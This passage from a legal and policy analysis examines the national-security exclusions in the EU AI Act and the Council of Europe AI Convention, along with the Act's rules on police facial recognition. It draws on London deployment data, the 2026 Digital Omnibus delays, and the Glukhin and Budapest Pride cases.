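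The Act applies to Europol and Frontex, as Korff had wanted, but it gives AI in the EU's large information systems for policing, borders and asylum a long grace period. Under Article 111 of the 2024 text, such AI need not comply until 31 December 2030 if it goes into service before 2 August 2027. This is an improvement on the Commission's draft, which had set no final deadline. Statewatch calls the result a total exemption until 2030, which slightly overstates it, because the Act's bans apply to these systems in the meantime.

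The delay matters most for two of these systems, the visa system and the one that will authorise travel by visitors who do not need a visa. Both are to use algorithmic profiling to judge whether applicants pose a "security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risk". This profiling resembles the passenger screening on which Korff based his argument. The applicants are mostly outside the EU, so even after 2030 the Act will not entitle them to an explanation.

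### The AI Convention

The Council of Europe adopted the AI Convention in May 2024. Article 3(4) excludes matters relating to national defence without conditions, a simpler approach than the EU's. Korff had argued against this explicit exclusion.

Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national-security interests, on the understanding that it conducts them consistently with international law, including human-rights law, and with respect for democratic institutions. A state may therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services. A December 2023 draft, which Constantino and van der Linden discuss, would have exempted only the protection of "essential" national-security interests, but the adopted text omits that word.

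The condition about human rights restates obligations the states already have. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar, analysed both exclusions on Verfassungsblog in December 2024. She found the convention's clause especially hard to justify because the Human Rights Convention has no exclusion for national security, and noted that EU members remain liable under that older treaty if their use of AI violates human rights.

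The AI Convention has been slow to take effect. It enters into force three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but does not count towards the three because it is not a member. When Albania became the 21st signatory a month later, the Dutch government's Treaty Database did not list when the convention would enter into force for the EU.

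### The governments' case

No government or EU institution appears to have published a reply to Korff's opinion, but the legislators answered the same argument in Recital 24. They justified the national-security exclusion by citing Article 4(2), the "specific nature and operational needs" of security work, and the national rules that already govern it. For military AI, they also cited the EU's defence policy and kept Slovenia's argument that international law is the more appropriate framework.

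Constantino and van der Linden replied to the treaty argument by citing the *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, from which they concluded that Article 4(2) did not require the exclusion. Danes je nov dan, a Slovenian member of the EDRi network, took the same view in EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025). They are right that the EU could have gone further, but, as with military products, it was not obliged to legislate just because it had the power to.

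The argument from national rules is stronger in some countries than in others. Constantino and van der Linden acknowledged that a 2017 law requires the Dutch intelligence services to ensure that their data are accurate and complete and that their models are trustworthy. These duties resemble the AI Act's requirements for human oversight and accuracy, so arguably the Dutch services need no second set. The two lawyers asked what would happen in states whose intelligence agencies have a record of questionable practices. Without common rules, people there have only the protection their own governments choose to give.

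Operational need is largely a matter of secrecy. An agency that tells a regulator how its software works, or enters it in a public register, may help the people it is watching. The Act already deals with this problem for the police. They register high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and regulators have only limited access to "sensitive operational data". Statewatch objects that both rules weaken scrutiny, but the rules show that legislators knew how to protect secrets without excluding a whole field from the Act.

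The Geneva Conventions and the older Hague rules already bind armies in war, whatever software they use. Constantino and van der Linden also took seriously the view that AI might improve military decisions, and that refusing to use it could therefore be irresponsible. But they questioned whether AI can tell fighters from civilians or judge whether harm is proportionate, and they pointed out that courts enforce the laws of war years later, if at all. The governments' argument has a further gap, because those laws mainly govern armed conflict and offer little guidance on a program that an army uses to guard its barracks in peacetime.

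### How much the exclusion matters in practice

Vogiatzoglou agreed with part of Korff's legal case but was less worried about the consequences. She argued that Article 2(3) departs from La Quadrature du Net because it applies "regardless of the type of entity", whereas the Court of Justice distinguished purely governmental activity from duties imposed on companies. Governments had tried nearly the same wording in 2021 in a proposed regulation on electronic privacy. She considered the Court's rulings part of the EU's primary law, and so held that they take precedence over the Act, although she qualified her claim of a conflict with "arguably".

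The qualification is needed because the Court was interpreting an older directive with a differently worded exclusion, and it did not hold that every new EU law must cover private companies that work for security agencies. Judges could narrow Article 2(3) by reading "national security" strictly, but would find it harder to disregard words that legislators chose deliberately.

Vogiatzoglou's practical argument is stronger. Data-protection law continues to apply when an agency's system relies on personal data that internet providers or police originally collected. The Charter therefore applies too, including the right to a remedy on which Korff relied. Intelligence agencies also often lack the money and skill to build their own AI, so they buy it from companies. A company that also wants police customers must either comply with the Act or maintain a separate product for security agencies. Vogiatzoglou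 doubted that a separate product would be profitable, and she suspected that the exclusion might be more of a "power play" than something governments would use.

She also expected difficulty separating national security from public security, which EU law does regulate. The Court defines both in terms of threats to society's fundamental interests and distinguishes them mainly by how serious and immediate the threat is. When a software company puts a product on sale, it cannot know which kind of threat the product will be used against. This uncertainty might persuade cautious companies to comply with the Act, but it also makes it easier for governments to stretch the exclusion to border control or protests.

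The market argument holds for the quality of products but hardly at all for how they are used. An agency that buys a well-tested face-matching program can still use it on a crowd without the authorisation that police would need. Data-protection law may not help either if the agency has collected the images itself. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker expected the Act's exemptions to have little effect in practice, according to Biometric Update. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel replied, in effect, that oversight mostly begins only after people's rights have been violated.

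ECNL's own assessment was harsher. In April 2024, Computer Weekly's *EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law* reported ECNL's warning that governments could invoke national security to introduce mass biometric surveillance that the Act otherwise prohibits. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, regretted that the Council had weakened the bans but defended the Act, saying that without it the EU would have "no instrument to hold the AI industry accountable".

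### Early tests

By early 2026 there was still little evidence of governments relying on Article 2(3). Prabu and Wisniak (2026) collected examples for ECNL in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, but conceded that secrecy makes them hard to find. The clearest case of AI in security work came from France, which has allowed its intelligence services to search communications data by algorithm since 2015 and in 2024 authorised an experimental algorithm to look for foreign interference. Those powers come from French law, and Prabu and Wisniak did not report that France had used the AI Act's exclusion to defend them. Hungary had not invoked the exclusion for its use of face recognition against protesters either.

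Their best evidence of abuse concerned welfare. Spain has used a program called BOSCO since 2017 to decide who receives help with electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency group, asked for the source code in 2018, and the government refused, citing national security. In 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court rejected that justification and ordered the government to provide access. Serbia, which is outside the EU, had similarly refused its equality commissioner access to a welfare algorithm.

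Neither dispute arose under the AI Act, but both show how readily officials may apply a security label to software that has no obvious connection with defending the state. The Spanish ruling shows that a court can reject the label, though it took Civio seven years. Civio also knew that BOSCO existed, whereas people flagged by a secret program usually do not know about it.

Prabu and Wisniak urged campaigners to bring cases that would apply the Court of Justice's conditions to Article 2(3). They left open whether rulings about telephone and internet records extend to AI. The EU has since amended the Act, but the opening of Article 2(3) is unchanged in Eduverse's copy of the revised text, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

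Danes je nov dan is trying to narrow the exclusion through national law. In November 2025 it asked Slovenia, whose Council presidency had first proposed the exclusion, to define strictly when its authorities may use AI for national security. It also wants the government to list all public-sector AI, including security systems, in a public register. Slovenia could do both without a change to the AI Act, since Article 2(3) leaves national security to the member states.

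## Police biometric identification: from Korff's call for a ban to the rules in force

Most of Korff's opinion concerned fields that governments wanted to keep out of the AI Act, but Conclusion 11 addressed a practice that the Commission's draft already covered. Korff called for a ban on all remote biometric identification in public spaces, whether police match faces live or search recordings afterwards, because he considered it unreliable, discriminatory and opaque. The draft banned only live use by police, with exceptions.

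The European Parliament partly agreed with Korff. Its June 2023 position would have banned live biometric identification in public places outright and let police search recordings only in cases of serious crime and with a judge's permission. EU governments wanted exceptions for live use as well, and the December deal included them.

### False alarms when few people are wanted

Like the imagined intelligence agency's risk scores, face recognition can produce mostly false alerts when very few of the people scanned are wanted. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

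In an example with invented figures, cameras scan 100,000 people, of whom 10 are wanted. The software correctly matches 99% of wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else. It produces about 10 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so roughly ten out of eleven people officers stop are not the ones they are looking for.

Police can improve these odds by putting cameras where wanted people are likely to pass. They can also set the software to require a closer match, which reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people. A longer watchlist increases false alerts because the software compares each face with every entry, and each comparison could produce a false match.

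### Results from London

The AI Act does not bind British police, but their use of live face recognition is a useful test of the technology. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*. The software wrongly flagged 10 people. Officers didn't stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

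That is about one false alert for every 300,000 faces, far below the rate in the illustration. At that rate, nearly everyone the software flagged would be on the list. Deployment records cited by SE Londoner, a local news site, show that 87.5% of London's alerts were false in 2020, compared with 0.56% in 2025. Korff therefore had good grounds for calling the technology unreliable in 2022, but the London figures no longer support that claim.

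They have limits, though, because the force counts its own errors and a false-alert rate leaves out the wanted people whom the cameras miss. Korff (2022), in *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments*, wanted independent experts to test and audit such systems continuously, for missed targets as well as false alarms, and outside scientists to have access to the results and the underlying data.

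A rare mistake can also be serious. In February 2024 the cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson near London Bridge station. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents.

Korff's charge of discrimination is harder to dismiss. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends partly on the proportion of black people among those who walked past the cameras. If it was 40%, chance alone would produce eight or more black people among 10 errors about once in 80 times; if it was half, about once in 18. A watchlist with many black people on it could also produce the imbalance, even if the software were equally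 accurate for everyone.

### What better accuracy would not fix

More accurate software would produce fewer false alerts and could make errors equally rare for every ethnic group, but it would not change where police put the cameras. Research by Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, found that over half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas with larger black populations than average, such as Thornton Heath, where 40% of residents are black. Even with flawless software, police would still check black Londoners more often than others, and so catch more of them for the same offences. The Met responds that it sends the cameras where there is more crime.

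Accuracy doesn't settle who belongs on a watchlist either. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil-liberties group, objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some were on the list because a court had imposed conditions on them. In July 2025 an alert in Lewisham led officers to a registered sex offender. They found him using a browser that hid his search history, which breached a court order, and he went to prison. Supporters can fairly call that a success, but checking up on people is a broader purpose than finding fugitives, and somebody has to decide how far it extends.

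Human-rights law weighs an intrusion against what it achieves, and two London trials of live facial recognition had very different results. In a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or one for about every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and led to one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The rail trial was excellent by the usual measure of accuracy, but it achieved almost nothing that could justify scanning so many people.

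The objection about protest would remain even if every camera worked perfectly. People may stay away from a demonstration because they expect the police to identify them, and more accurate cameras give them more reason to expect it.

Korff's complaint about opacity applies less to face recognition than to the risk scores he mainly wrote about. Perhaps nobody can explain how a neural network matched two faces, but an officer or a judge can compare the two pictures and see whether they show the same person. Someone the police stop is more likely to need an explanation of why they were put on a watchlist, which is a human decision.

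### Live identification under Article 5

The ban in Article 5(1)(h) has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers police, and anyone acting for them, who use "real-time" remote biometric identification in places open to the public. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban applies only when all of these elements are present. It doesn't cover a shop that scans customers on its own behalf to catch thieves, although data-protection law and the rules for high-risk systems may apply. The police can't avoid the ban by adding a short delay to live matching.

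Police may use live identification for three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat;
- to find or identify suspects in crimes listed in Annex II, such as murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the national maximum sentence is at least four years.

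The police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law authorising live identification, and a state may adopt all three purposes, some of them or none. The police force must then assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. As in the Commission's draft, each use needs permission from a court or an independent administrative authority, which must consider how long the use will last, where it will take place and whom it will affect. The police must also report each use to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, and to the national data-protection authority.

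Suppose a man abducts a child at a railway station and the police want to search for her with the station's cameras. If they cannot get permission in time, they may start at once and register the system later, but they must apply for permission within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. The Act does not let them delay the impact assessment, so a force that has never done one cannot lawfully begin, however urgent the case.

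An officer may not arrest someone solely because of a software match. Article 14 also requires two trained people to confirm each identification separately, although national law may waive this for the police on the ground that it is disproportionate. Article 2(3) exempts a force acting exclusively for national security from all these rules.

### Searches of recordings

The rules for identifying people in recordings are looser than those for live identification. The legislators' reason, given in *Recital 32*, is that live identification has immediate effects and leaves little opportunity to check or correct the result. Detectives who search recorded footage have time to compare pictures and look for other evidence. They can also do things that live cameras cannot, such as searching months of footage to find out who attended a meeting.

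Article 26(10) requires police who search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person to obtain permission beforehand or within 48 hours. These searches can concern any criminal offence, whereas live searches for suspects are limited to the offences listed in Annex II. An administrative authority may give the permission if its decision is binding and a court can review it, but the article does not require that authority to be independent. Police may not carry out untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threatened crime or a missing person, and, as with live searches, they may not act against somebody solely on the software's result.

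The largest exception covers the first identification of a potential suspect. If a shop camera records an unknown robber, detectives may run his picture through a database without prior approval, as long as they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This is probably the search detectives most often want to make. Svenja Hahn, a liberal member of the European Parliament, objected that the final text had weakened the political deal, which required court approval and limited searches to a strict list of crimes. She called it an "attack on civil rights", according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights*.

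London's low error rate may not carry over to such searches. If the Met's watchlist had 10,000 entries and errors rise in proportion to the number of comparisons, software that makes one false match per 300,000 faces against that list would make one per 300 against a database of ten million. Poor footage would raise the error rate further. But a detective usually searches for one face rather than hundreds of thousands, so the total number of errors may still be small. The danger is that the database contains someone who closely resembles the robber and has no alibi.

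### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers biometrics. It therefore applies to Article 26(10), including the requirement to seek permission for searching recordings, and to the check by two people under Article 14. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states.

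Police may have even longer to comply for some systems. Under the 2024 text of Article 111(2), public authorities using high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly before then.

The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) add two new bans to Article 5 but leave point (h), the ban on live identification, unchanged. Article 5 itself requires an impact assessment and registration for live use, so police can't use the delay as a reason to skip them. The Omnibus did make the assessment easier by letting police reuse parts of the one they already do under data-protection law.

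In the meantime, police searches of recordings must still comply with Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data-protection law for police, as Recital 39 confirms. Article 10 allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, with a legal basis and appropriate safeguards. But it does not make them ask a court before each search, which is the main requirement Article 26(10) would add.

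### Korff's criticisms of the final text

Korff returned to the subject in early 2024, after the member states' governments had approved the final wording. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* reported his analysis. He said the ban on live identification applied only "in principle", subject to complex conditions and exceptions, and made three more specific criticisms.

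Korff pointed out that police need not notify regulators when they ask for permission, so regulators might hear about an operation only when it was over. He was right, because Article 5(4) sets no deadline for the notice and leaves the details to national law. Late notice does little harm if the authorising body has examined the request carefully, but it matters more if that body approves everything, because nobody else can then object in time. A member state could solve the problem by requiring police to send the notice on the same day as the request.

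Korff also warned that regulators might not see "sensitive operational data", and doubted that oversight would be effective without it. The final text does exclude such data from the notice. However, the AI Act leaves intact the Law Enforcement Directive, which entitles data-protection authorities to obtain the personal data and other information they need from the police. A regulator that suspects something can therefore investigate, but it is less likely to become suspicious if the notice contains little information.

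Korff's third criticism was about regulatory sandboxes, where developers test new systems under a regulator's supervision. He argued that identification systems tested there need neither an impact assessment nor registration, and that police might then use them in an emergency. This is only partly convincing for live identification, because Article 5 bans the use of such systems whether or not anyone has formally put them into service. It also requires an impact assessment for every permitted use and contains no exemption for sandboxes.

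Article 46(2) leaves a gap. If there is an imminent threat to life, or another urgent and exceptional reason of public security, police may put a high-risk system into service before it has passed the normal product checks and ask for approval during or after its use. They could, for example, take a program for searching recordings straight from a trial and use it on a real case. If the authorities then refuse approval, the police must stop using the system and discard the results, but by then they may already have questioned someone.

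### Is a limited ban better than none?

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, argues that minimum safeguards are better than none. Britain's experience lends his argument some support. Big Brother Watch complains that Britain has never passed a law to govern live face recognition, while the Met is increasing its use every week. Police in the EU need a specific national law and permission for each operation.

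But a law that sets conditions for a practice also makes it legitimate. A government that had no clear legal basis for live face recognition can now pass a law allowing it and say that it is following the AI Act. Whether Hacker or Korff is right depends on what police would have done without the Act. It should restrain police in countries where they were already scanning crowds, but it may encourage police elsewhere to begin.

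The Commission tried to keep the exceptions narrow in guidelines it issued in February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, the Commission says that both the impact assessment and the separate authorisation are required, and warns that feeling constantly watched may deter people from exercising freedom of assembly. It also acknowledges a gap in the ban, which doesn't apply where national law treats the search for a missing person as an administrative rather than a criminal matter. The General Data Protection Regulation governs those searches instead. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means.

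Member states may also adopt stricter rules, as the Commission reminded them in February 2024. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* encourages campaigners to push for such rules, and notes that a state could ban all live identification by police in public places and extend the ban to private companies. Article 26(10) also allows stricter national laws on identifying people from recordings. Any member state could therefore enact the whole of Korff's Conclusion 11, although the governments most interested in face recognition are the least likely to do so.

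### Protesters in Moscow and Budapest

The European Court of Human Rights first ruled on police face recognition in July 2023, in *Glukhin v. Russia*. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist. Police found pictures of this on Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. Glukhin believed the police had used face recognition to identify him from the pictures and to find him in the metro. The European Court accepted this, partly because Russia did not deny it.

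The Court unanimously found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression. He had protested peacefully and endangered nobody, so using such intrusive technology against him was not "necessary in a democratic society". The judges required detailed rules and strong safeguards for face recognition in general, and the highest level of justification for live use. They left room for police to use the technology against serious crime, and did not accept anything like Korff's complete ban. But they applied the Convention to pictures as well as to live cameras, which supports Korff's objection to treating recordings as a minor matter.

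Hungary soon provided a similar case inside the EU. In March 2025 its parliament banned gatherings that breach the country's restrictions on depicting homosexuality to minors, a measure aimed at Budapest Pride. Parliament also allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who commit petty offences, including attending a banned march. The fine for attending can reach 200,000 forints (about €500). Huge crowds marched in Budapest that June despite a police ban. In July the police said they would not take action against those who attended.

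Whether the Hungarian law breaches the AI Act depends largely on how fast the matching is. Civil-liberties groups, including the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, argued that the system could work quickly enough to count as live. It would then be unlawful, because identifying people for attending a march is not one of the three permitted purposes. If police take pictures at the march and search them a few days later, Article 5 does not apply, and the Omnibus has postponed Article 26(10) until December 2027. A marcher fined after such a search would have to rely on the Law Enforcement Directive and the Human Rights Convention. *Glukhin* would be a strong precedent, as it also concerned a peaceful protester and a minor offence, but Glukhin himself waited almost four years for his judgment.
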